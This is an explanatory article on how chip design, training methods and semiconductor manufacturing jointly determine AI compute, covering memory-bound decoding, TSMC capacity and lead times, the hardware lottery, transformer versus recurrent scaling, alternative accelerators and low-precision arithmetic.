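# How Chip Design, Training Methods and Semiconductor Supply Jointly Shape AI Progress

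## How chips, training methods and manufacturing determine AI compute

AI compute is the number of arithmetic operations available or used for training and running AI models. Almost all of it comes from accelerators, which are processors built for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the work in a neural network. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD and tensor processing units (TPUs) from Google. How much compute a developer has, and how much they can achieve with it, depend on the design of these chips, how engineers train and run models, and how many chips a few manufacturers can make.

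Chips, training methods and manufacturing affect one another. A new chip can make practical a training method that was too slow before, and a new method can shift the load from one part of a chip to another. A shortage of one component, such as memory, can delay chips whose other parts are ready.

Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is how many a chip performs per second. Many published figures confuse the two, but FLOP is like a distance and FLOP/s is like a speed.

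### The size of a training run

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in a guide to estimating training compute, reduce the quantity to four factors:

compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × time

Take an illustrative run on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which reach 35% of that peak for 100 days (8.64 million seconds):

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

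The illustrative run uses about 38 times as much compute as the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The peak figure depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number, because a chip can perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. It also depends on the vendor's conventions. Patel and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that vendors usually assume "structured sparsity", a regular pattern of zeros that the hardware can skip, in their headline figures. Without that assumption, the 18 to 20 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Nvidia quotes for its Blackwell chips in a four-bit format falls by about half. In the 16-bit format that has long been usual for training, Patel and Singh put the peak of Nvidia's B200,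 a Blackwell chip, at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to that of the chip in the example.

Large training runs never reach their hardware's peak speed. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30–50% of peak as typical for large distributed runs; memory bottlenecks and network delays account for the rest. In an older example from the notes, OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, or 2,500 days on a single V100 GPU. Assuming the GPU ran at 30% of its peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, training took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

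A second method estimates training compute without hardware data and serves as a check on the first. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the forward pass, in which the model turns an input into an output, takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust them, takes about four operations per parameter. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. With 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a model with a trillion parameters could train on about 126 trillion tokens.

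Training compute has grown partly because developers have used more chips. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of past growth to the number of chips, based on a sample of top-ten models, and 48% based on a top-five sample. The estimate excludes changes in the share of peak performance that chips achieved, because the sample was small and the trend slight.

Physical compute does not account for improvements in method. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If new methods reach the same performance with a third of the operations needed in the base year, the illustrative run has an effective compute of about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Estimates of the yearly gain are uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives estimates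 from fourfold to eightfold, depending on which family of models is used for the measurement and how progress is defined, and one 95% interval runs from no gain to tenfold.

### Training, inference and the idle chip

Developers usually start by pretraining a language model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then train it further. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference means running the trained model for users.

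Inference has two phases. In prefill, the system processes the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all earlier ones. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, computes intermediate results called keys and values for each token. Recomputing them at every step would repeat a great deal of work, so the system stores them in a KV cache and reads the cache for every new token.

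Decode makes poor use of an accelerator, and the reason is simple arithmetic. The weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Suppose the chip in the example can fetch 8 × 10¹² bytes per second. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it must perform

2.5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 8 × 10¹² ≈ 310 operations per byte fetched.

A weight in a 16-bit format takes up two bytes. When the system decodes for a single user, it uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. At that ratio, the arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time.

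For example, a model with 70 billion parameters has 140 gigabytes of weights. For each token, the chip takes 17.5 milliseconds to fetch the weights and only 0.056 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It can therefore produce at most about 57 tokens per second for a single user, even with twice the peak FLOP/s. Doubling its memory bandwidth would double that limit. Engineers call such work memory-bound because the speed at which data reaches the processor limits it.

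Patel and Singh use the general form of this reasoning, the roofline model. The achievable rate is the smaller of two numbers: the chip's peak FLOP/s, and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the operations the program performs per byte. Calculation limits prefill, whereas memory bandwidth limits decode. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the chip uses each weight it reads from memory for all 2,000, so the program performs about 2,000 operations per byte. Calculation also limits pretraining.

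Batching eases the memory bottleneck in decode. If 300 users share the chip, one fetch of the weights serves all of them, and the operations per byte rise to about 300. Batching doesn't help with the KV cache, because each user has a separate one. Attention, the part of the transformer that reads the cache, therefore stays memory-bound at any batch size, and in long conversations the cache can be about as large as the weights.

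Training by reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because the model produces its attempts by decoding. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI development, predicts that leading companies will shift compute away from pretraining and towards later stages of training and the automation of research. To the extent that this happens, memory bandwidth matters more in training than the 35% in the example suggests.

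*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, by the Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026), argues that chip design has worsened the mismatch between arithmetic and memory bandwidth. They report that the peak arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while bandwidth rose only 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep widening. However, their peak figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which AI hardly uses. The trend is less steady for 16-bit arithmetic. Dividing peak rate by bandwidth in Patel and Singh's specifications gives about 156 operations per byte for the A100 of 2020, 296 for the H100 of 2022, 206 for the H200 and 281 for the B200. The H200's ratio is lower than the H100's because Nvidia kept the same arithmetic and fitted faster memory, an upgrade aimed at decode. The ratio is higher in shorter number formats because the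 peak rate rises while the memory bandwidth stays the same.

### From design to data centre

An accelerator passes through several companies before it performs any useful operation. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra is a convenient one to follow.

Nvidia designs the chip, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, manufactures it. A foundry is a company that makes chips for other firms. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, which caps the size of a single die. Nvidia gets around this limit by joining two dies. According to Nvidia, the two dies in Blackwell Ultra are made on TSMC's 4NP process, have 208 billion transistors in total, and are connected by a link of 10 terabytes per second that lets programs treat them as one processor.

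SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies and connecting them vertically through the stack. Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of HBM, with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. Memory and logic production partly overlap, because the die at the bottom of an HBM stack is a logic chip, and TSMC counts such base dies among the products that use its 3-nanometre capacity.

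Advanced packaging then joins processor dies and memory stacks. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), combines them in one unit with far denser wiring than a circuit board allows. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* treats logic wafers, CoWoS and HBM as the supply-chain components to track for the four leading designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It notes that a count of finished chips does not show which component is in short supply, since two accelerators can differ widely in the memory, packaging and silicon they need.

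Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn build the packaged chips into servers, and Nvidia also sells complete systems under its own name. Nvidia's DGX B200 holds eight Blackwell GPUs and draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts. The illustrative run would need 12,500 of these servers, which together would draw about 179 megawatts, or about 193 megawatts including the 8% that Epoch AI adds for cooling and other overheads.

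The data centre's owner, typically a cloud company, and the local grid operator are responsible for finding a site with that much power. Generation is often not the slowest part. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) notes that developers can sometimes plan or contract large power plants faster than high-voltage lines, which need permits, land and long construction. In West London, where data centres had taken up much of the local grid capacity, some housing developers heard from 2022 on that they might wait until 2037 for a connection.

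### How fast each part can change

Software changes fastest, because programmers can alter it on chips that are already running. GPTQ, a method for storing weights in three or four bits each, can convert a 175-billion-parameter model in a few GPU-hours, according to Patel and Singh. Storing weights in four bits instead of 16 cuts the weight data fetched during decoding to about a quarter. Inventing and testing such a method takes longer than applying it. In *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year roadmap by thirty researchers from universities and industry, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI methods change over months and hardware over years. Chip designers therefore have to guess at future workloads, while model developers fit their methods to chips that reflect the workloads of several years ago.

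Vendors now release new accelerators roughly every year, but each chip takes longer than that to design. TSMC has said it works with customers at least two to three years in advance, according to remarks reproduced on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum. Vendors presumably maintain the annual schedule by having several design teams work at once, each on a different generation. A designer who spots a new bottleneck today therefore can't necessarily remove it within twelve months.

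Factories take even longer. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in April, chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei said that a new fab (a chip factory) takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. A decision to build one now would therefore yield its full supply of wafers in three to five years. Construction of TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete by April 2026, but Wei scheduled volume production there for the second half of 2027. A new 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, is due in the first half of 2027 and one in Japan in 2028. Wei expected supply to stay very tight in the meantime.

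A new manufacturing process takes the longest. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July, Wei said that developing a process such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years. A14, due in volume in 2028, offers 10 to 15% more speed than the current 2-nanometre process at the same power, or 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. These gains are small compared with the doublings that a shorter number format can bring, but unlike a change of format, they don't reduce numerical accuracy.

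Money shortens these delays only a little. Between January and July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, but Wei still insisted that there were no shortcuts. Quartz (2026) reports that he also blamed slow environmental permits and a lack of skilled construction workers for delays to the company's plans in the United States. TSMC can adapt existing factories sooner than it can build new ones. It is converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work and getting more wafers from lines already running. It is also now willing to add capacity to a process after output has reached its target, which it previously avoided.

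A single developer can also increase its compute by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. The AI 2027 forecast projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5-fold, so that the company's own compute grows 3.4-fold. The share cannot keep growing for long, because it cannot exceed 100%.

### Why the gains do not simply multiply

The compute formula multiplies chip speed, the number of chips made and algorithmic efficiency, but these factors are not independent. Doubling all three therefore often does not raise effective compute eightfold.

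An estimate of AI compute starts with the number of chips and the peak performance of each. According to Patel and Singh, the H100 reaches about 990 × 10¹² FLOP/s with one die, and the B200 reaches about 2,250 × 10¹² with two dies made on a closely related TSMC process. Peak performance has therefore more than doubled per chip but risen by about 14% per die. A foundry with a fixed supply of wafers can make roughly half as many two-die chips as one-die chips of the same die size, so a forecast that multiplies a steady number of chips by the new peak assumes more silicon than the foundry can produce. Such a forecast can also assume too much HBM, because each new chip uses more memory.

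A chip's peak rate and the share of that peak it achieves are also linked. AMD's MI300X has a higher peak than the H100, at 1,307 × 10¹² FLOP/s, but in independent tests it reached only about 620 × 10¹², which was slower than the H100. Patel and Singh attribute this to AMD's less mature software. Better software could roughly double the MI300X's compute without using more wafers.

Speeding up one part of a chip can make another part the bottleneck, as happened with the attention calculation. Attention consists of matrix multiplications with a step between them, softmax, that requires many exponentials, and separate hardware units handle the two kinds of work. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell doubled the rate of matrix arithmetic, but the exponential units and on-chip memory traffic did not keep up and became the new limit. Programmers responded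 with FlashAttention-4, a version of a widely used attention program that replaces hardware exponentials with polynomial approximations. Nvidia doubled the exponential rate in Blackwell Ultra. Its successor, Rubin, computes exponentials at twice the original Blackwell's rate for 32-bit numbers and four times that rate for 16-bit numbers, according to Nvidia figures cited in *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026).

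Even then, the whole calculation did not speed up proportionally. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) compares Blackwell Ultra with the earlier Blackwell on four-bit attention. The newer chip has a higher four-bit peak and twice the exponential rate, but the same 256 kilobytes of special working memory in each processor block. In a test on sequences of 32,768 tokens, the newer chip reached 2,945 × 10¹² FLOP/s, against 2,998 × 10¹² on the older one. The tested Blackwell Ultra had slightly fewer active blocks and a slightly lower clock. Adjusting for both puts it a little ahead, but still far short of the 1.5-fold gain one might expect from the faster arithmetic.

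Some improvements in method also require more hardware. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, so it can grow without a matching growth in operations. But all the experts must stay in memory because any of them may be used for the next token. Ma and Patterson say this helps training but burdens inference, which needs more memory and more communication between chips. If HBM is scarce, a developer may be unable to serve the model even though the method makes it cheap to train.

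The most serious doubt about effective compute is that it multiplies physical compute by algorithmic efficiency, though the efficiency gain may itself depend on the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures the effect of individual innovations in language-model training and finds that most bring small gains, which are about the same at every scale and together amount to less than tenfold. Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain (in logarithms) at 2023 levels of compute: the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, and a better division of compute between model size and training data, known as the Chinchilla recipe. Both bring greater benefits in larger training runs, so a laboratory with little compute would have gained far less from them.

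*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple model of this. The usual assumption is C = A × T, where C is capability, A the quality of algorithms and T training compute. In the extreme alternative, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so raising A above T adds nothing. With T fixed, capability then levels off at T². Even a sudden leap in algorithms, say from automated research, could not raise capability past that level until fabs produced more chips.

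The paper calls the case against the usual assumption conclusive, which seems too strong. The 88% figure rests on extrapolation, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* itself stresses that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on which older algorithm is used for comparison. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allows that efficiency gains may vary with scale but lacks the data to test this in detail. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also raises the objection to its own model that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they knew larger runs were coming. If compute had stayed constant, they might have looked for, and found, methods that work at a fixed size. The historical record is a poor guide to whether they would have, since compute grew throughout the years it covers.

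## Graphics processors and the transformer

The largest gain in that record came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Much of the transformer's success is due to the GPU, a chip engineers developed for video games. A game has to compute the colours of millions of pixels many times a second, so a GPU runs the same simple operation on many numbers at once. Neural networks need much the same kind of arithmetic, and researchers began to train them on GPUs in the 2000s.

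### From games to neural networks

Most of the ideas behind deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, were decades old by then. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates backpropagation, the procedure behind the backward pass, to 1963, and deep convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, to 1982. Yet researchers did not widely accept deep networks as promising until about three decades later. Hooker attributes the delay largely to hardware. Ordinary processors (CPUs) move data to and from memory through a single channel, and multiplying large matrices quickly used up its capacity.

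Some researchers argued as early as the 1980s that neural networks needed massively parallel machines. Companies built parallel computers, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, but designed them for the logic programs that dominated AI at the time. The few neural-network chips made in the 1990s sold too poorly to fund better versions.

GPUs had plenty of buyers because people played video games. Hooker notes that Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another group managed the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

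The best-known early success was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) dates the present wave of AI to it. According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, AlexNet had 60 million parameters and relied on efficient GPU code. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network's size was limited by that memory and by how long the developers were willing to wait.

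### Why the transformer trains in parallel

Before 2017 the leading networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, the hidden state. In its simplest form, the state after token *t* is

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U eₜ)

Here eₜ is a list of numbers that represents the token, W and U are matrices of weights, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. An LSTM adds gates that control what the state keeps and forgets, but each state still depends on the previous one. A GPU can compute all the products U eₜ at once, but it must compute h₁, h₂ and h₃ in order, and the backward pass runs through the same chain in reverse. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and that extra processors don't shorten the chain.

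A developer can still give the GPU more to do by training on many texts at once. With 64 texts of 2,000 tokens each, the GPU multiplies W by 64 states at every step, for 2,000 steps in a row. If it fetches W from memory each time, in a 16-bit format, it performs about 64 operations per byte, well short of the 310 that the chip in the earlier example needs. More texts would help, but *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, points out that memory limits how many long texts the GPU can process at once.

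*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) got rid of the recurrence. Earlier models had used attention as an addition to a recurrent network, whereas the transformer uses attention alone to connect tokens. For each token it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares every query with every key, and softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. The output for a token is the sum of all the values, multiplied by these weights. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

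attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. No row has to wait for the output of another row in the same layer, so the GPU can handle all tokens in a few large matrix multiplications. The layers still run one after another, but there are far fewer layers than tokens. In training, the text is known in advance, so the model can practise predicting every next token at the same time. (It masks the later tokens, or each position would simply read off its answer.) For the 64 texts, the GPU now applies each weight to 128,000 tokens at once instead of 64.

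The transformer set a record in machine translation after only twelve hours of training on eight of Nvidia's P100 GPUs, or four GPU-days. However, attention compares all pairs of tokens, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 2,000 tokens has 4 million pairs, and one of 20,000 has 400 million. The transformer also loses its parallelism during decoding. A recurrent network would have an advantage there, since its state stays the same size while the transformer's KV cache keeps growing.

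Chip designers were meanwhile adding units for matrix products. Nvidia's V100, also from 2017, has tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in one operation. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications but only 32 input numbers, so the chip uses each number it fetches four times. Tensor cores raised the V100's peak speed to about eight times its ordinary 32-bit rate. Nvidia announced the chip a month before the transformer paper came out, so it must have designed the tensor cores for neural networks in general. Some later changes, such as the faster exponentials in Blackwell Ultra, address a bottleneck in the transformer's attention calculation.

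### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost out for decades because they suited the available tools poorly, and succeeded once better-suited tools existed. Hooker worries that other ideas are now losing out for the same reason.

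Hooker argues that specialised chips make the problem worse. While CPUs improved steadily, nearly every program got faster, including programs for unpopular ideas, but an accelerator speeds up matrix multiplication far more than anything else. Her example is the capsule network, an image classifier meant to cope better with rotated objects and with the way parts form a whole. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. Chip designers have little reason to fix this, because it is safer to optimise for a method that already has customers. By the figures Hooker cites, a next-generation chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if it is used for more than three years.

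*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to generative AI. Developers might keep choosing transformers because the hardware suits that architecture, and neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware, because writing algorithms for chips that are not yet common helps create a market for them. Blackwell Ultra gives this some support, since Nvidia removed a bottleneck in attention that programmers had been working around. But attention already had an enormous market, and it is much harder to see who would have paid for a chip designed for capsule networks.

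The argument is hard to test, as Hooker admits, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Capsule networks may have failed for other reasons. The transformer may have won on merit, because its predictions improve more with additional compute than an LSTM's do.

### Whether the transformer also scales better

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a group at MIT, compares the two designs directly. The group trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They then fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each level of compute. Loss, L, measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and C is training compute in FLOP:

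transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 represents the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.28, or 1.9-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The measured advantage was about 8-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017 gives 77-fold.

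This comparison is a good reply to the hardware lottery argument because it measures operations rather than hours, so an LSTM isn't penalized for leaving much of a GPU idle. The transformer would still do better on a chip that ran both designs equally well.

The comparison may still be unfair to recurrent networks. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the MIT group found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, so more tuning might narrow the gap. If GPUs are the reason so few people worked on LSTMs, transformers' better scaling is partly a result of the hardware lottery. The group also used a standard LSTM and left out later variants.

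One of those variants is xLSTM, which removes the obstacle to parallel training. According to *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), recurrent networks need sequential training because the recurrence is nonlinear. In the formula above, the tanh is the culprit. Suppose instead that the state follows a linear rule, Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ + bₜ, where aₜ and bₜ depend only on the current token. Then two steps merge into one of the same form:

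S₂ = (a₂a₁)S₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

A GPU can merge all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about 11 rounds for 2,000 steps.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared such a network with transformers in 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. xLSTM reached a lower loss at every compute budget. The paper attributes this to xLSTM's way of connecting tokens, which takes less compute and so leaves more for a larger model. The result needs some caution because the researchers include xLSTM's developers, the training recipe came from an earlier xLSTM model, and the transformers were of the plain Llama 2 type, without mixture of experts. GPT-4's training also took over 200 times as much compute as the largest of these runs.

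Still, if the result holds, recurrence itself was not the weakness, since a recurrent network redesigned for parallel training on a GPU can compete with the transformer. The recurrent networks that fell far behind could not be trained that way. So I would not call the transformer's win pure luck, but the GPU did narrow the range of designs that were practical to scale up.

### Gains that appear only at large compute

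The same MIT study measured how much the smaller inventions contributed in terms of compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs only half the compute to reach the same loss as the old one, the gain is 2. In a series of ablations, the group took a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

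Most gains were small. Normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, gave a gain of 1.87 when done before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. The AdamW optimiser gave a gain of 1.67 over plain gradient descent, and a newer way of encoding token positions gave a gain of 1.44. Different learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference.

Multiplying all these gains, including the step from LSTM to transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the complete modern transformer achieved only a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM at this small scale. The group attributes the gap to the components of a modern model working well together. Putting one old part into a modern model hurts performance more than that part did in its original model, so the ablation overstates the value of the newer part.

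At the compute levels of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the study estimates by extrapolation that the move from LSTMs to early transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla recipe by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the total is only about 20, less than the 32-fold gain over ten years that the study attributes to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip. Most of the measured efficiency gain therefore appears only in large training runs.

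The total of 3,360 seems much less certain than the direction of the effect. The largest transformer in the experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 figure is some 65,000 times larger. When the group changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* points to data as another source of progress. The September 2026 experiment combined model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the results on simple benchmark questions. Better data brought a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. This is consistent with the MIT result because the oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the big step to that design came before the period tested. The write-up adds that the main value of newer recipes may have been to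 make very large runs possible, which a small test can't show.

Evidence also suggests that the MIT study understates the effect of scale. It assigns mixture of experts a constant 2-fold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute. Their estimates differ, with one putting the gain at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

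All this makes the hardware lottery harsher. If a method's advantage shows only in large runs, a small experiment can make a good idea look mediocre. A new method for GPUs can get a large test once a laboratory is willing to pay for it, but a method that needs a new kind of chip must also wait until someone has built thousands of them.

### Three alternatives to the GPU

Hooker lists computing inside memory, optical processors and brain-inspired chips among the research directions that struggle to get funding because they have no immediate market. Chen and colleagues write that computers now use more energy to move data than to calculate with it. They want AI to become 1,000 times more efficient within ten years, partly through hardware that calculates where the data are already stored.

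In-memory computing performs calculations in the memory cells that store the weights. Each cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance G. A voltage V, which represents an input, drives a current G × V through the cell, and the currents from all cells on the same wire add up to a sum of products. A grid of wires can therefore multiply a whole matrix by a list of inputs in one step, without moving any weights. However, the currents are noisy, and converting them back into digital numbers takes energy and space.

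*Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux et al., 2025) presents a design of such a circuit for the KV cache. The test case was text processing at the level of GPT-2, a small model by today's standards. From simulations, Leroux and colleagues estimate that attention would take up to 100 times less time and up to 10,000 times less energy than on a GPU. These estimates cover attention only, so in the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters, the chip would still need 17.5 milliseconds per token to fetch the weights.

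The circuits also distort the arithmetic, so an ordinary trained model does not work on them unchanged, and the group had to devise a way to adapt GPT-2's weights. Larger models would probably need training that simulates the distortion, along with software that assigns each part of a model to a memory array and corrects for drift. Manufacturers would have to mass-produce dense analogue memory, either on the same wafers as the logic or as a separate chip in the package.

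An optical processor multiplies by dimming light. A beam represents an input, a modulator lets through a fraction that represents the weight, and a detector adds up several beams. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed et al., 2025) describes a processor of this kind from the American company Lightmatter. It ran ResNet (an image classifier), BERT (a language model from 2018) and a program that plays Atari games, with accuracy close to that of electronic chips on many of the tasks. Earlier optical chips had run only simplified tests.

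Lightmatter's photonic processor performs 65.5 × 10¹² operations per second on about 80 watts, or about 0.8 × 10¹² per watt. Nvidia's DGX B200 server performs about 1.3 × 10¹² per watt at its 16-bit peak. The number formats differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no energy saving yet. The weights still come from electronic memory, and decode remains memory-bound. Wider use would require models that tolerate small errors in the light signal, software that cuts large matrices into blocks that fit the optical grid, factories for photonic chips, and additional advanced packaging to join those chips to electronic ones. Optical links between ordinary chips, which Lightmatter also sells, are a nearer prospect.

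Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips keep memory beside many small processing units, which send signals only when something changes, so the chip does less work when little is changing. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's research chip Loihi 2. In preliminary results, it achieved up to three times the throughput with half the energy of a transformer on a small GPU for mobile devices.

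The model avoids matrix multiplication. Its weights are limited to −1, 0 and 1, so multiplying becomes adding, subtracting or skipping, and it uses a linear recurrence in place of attention. Developers can train such a model on GPUs, but they have to choose the design before training and can't simply convert an existing transformer. They would also need programming tools as mature as those for GPUs. Manufacturing is less of a problem, since Loihi 2 is a digital chip that Intel makes with conventional methods. Whether the approach works for much larger models is still an open question. A model with 70 billion parameters is about 190 times larger than this one and would have to run across many chips that exchange signals constantly.

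### Whether any could matter by 2030

Proponents can fairly object that these comparisons favour the GPU. Researchers developed ResNet, BERT and GPT-2 on GPUs or Google's TPUs, so testing a new chip on these models resembles testing neural networks on the CPUs of 1990. The shortage of memory and packaging also gives buyers a reason to consider chips they would otherwise ignore, if those chips do not need the same scarce parts.

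Long lead times are the main reason for doubt. Hooker cites 10 to 20 years for hardware based on new materials. Even with familiar materials, a new factory takes three to five years to reach full output by TSMC's account, so one approved in late 2026 would reach it between 2029 and 2031. All three demonstrations are far smaller than a current frontier model, and no company is likely to approve a factory based on them. GPUs will keep improving in the meantime. Processors that hold the weights in ordinary on-chip memory, such as those of Groq and Cerebras, already avoid much of the data movement, and they use digital circuits that foundries know how to make.

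None of the three is therefore likely to do a noticeable share of frontier training by 2030. Inference is a more likely use, because the weights stay fixed and data movement uses the most energy there. Neuromorphic and in-memory chips could be used in phones, sensors and robots, where a small model and low power draw are enough. For data centres, the key evidence would be a manufactured chip that runs a model with tens of billions of parameters at full accuracy and uses less energy than a GPU server, including the energy for memory and conversion. If no such chip exists by about 2028, too little time would remain to build up production by 2030.

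## Four-bit training on Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin

GPUs have stayed ahead of such alternatives partly by calculating with numbers that have fewer and fewer bits. Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply four-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones, and on Blackwell Ultra the ratio is six to one. But ordinary training fails at four bits, so researchers had to change the procedure before training could use this speed.

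### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally traces the peak inference speed of a single Nvidia chip from about 4 × 10¹² operations per second in 2012 to 4,000 × 10¹² in 2023. He splits the gain into four factors:

16 (number formats) × 12.5 (specialised instructions) × 2.5 (manufacturing process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

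Shorter numbers save a lot of energy. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the work to about a quarter. Specialised instructions also save energy, because each one does more arithmetic for the same overhead. By Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, while a single multiply-add takes 1.5. A tensor-core instruction performs 128 operations for the same 30 picojoules.

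Smaller transistors contributed little, although Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometre to a 5-nanometre process over the period. In earlier decades, engineers could rely on smaller transistors for most of their gains, until heat became a limit, according to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog.

This is Nvidia's own account, and it compares performance on 32-bit numbers in 2012 with performance on eight-bit numbers with sparsity in 2023. A developer who used 16-bit numbers and no sparsity gained about 250-fold. Dally also measures manufacturing's contribution by performance per watt, but smaller transistors also made room for the tensor cores, and counting that effect would give manufacturing a larger share.

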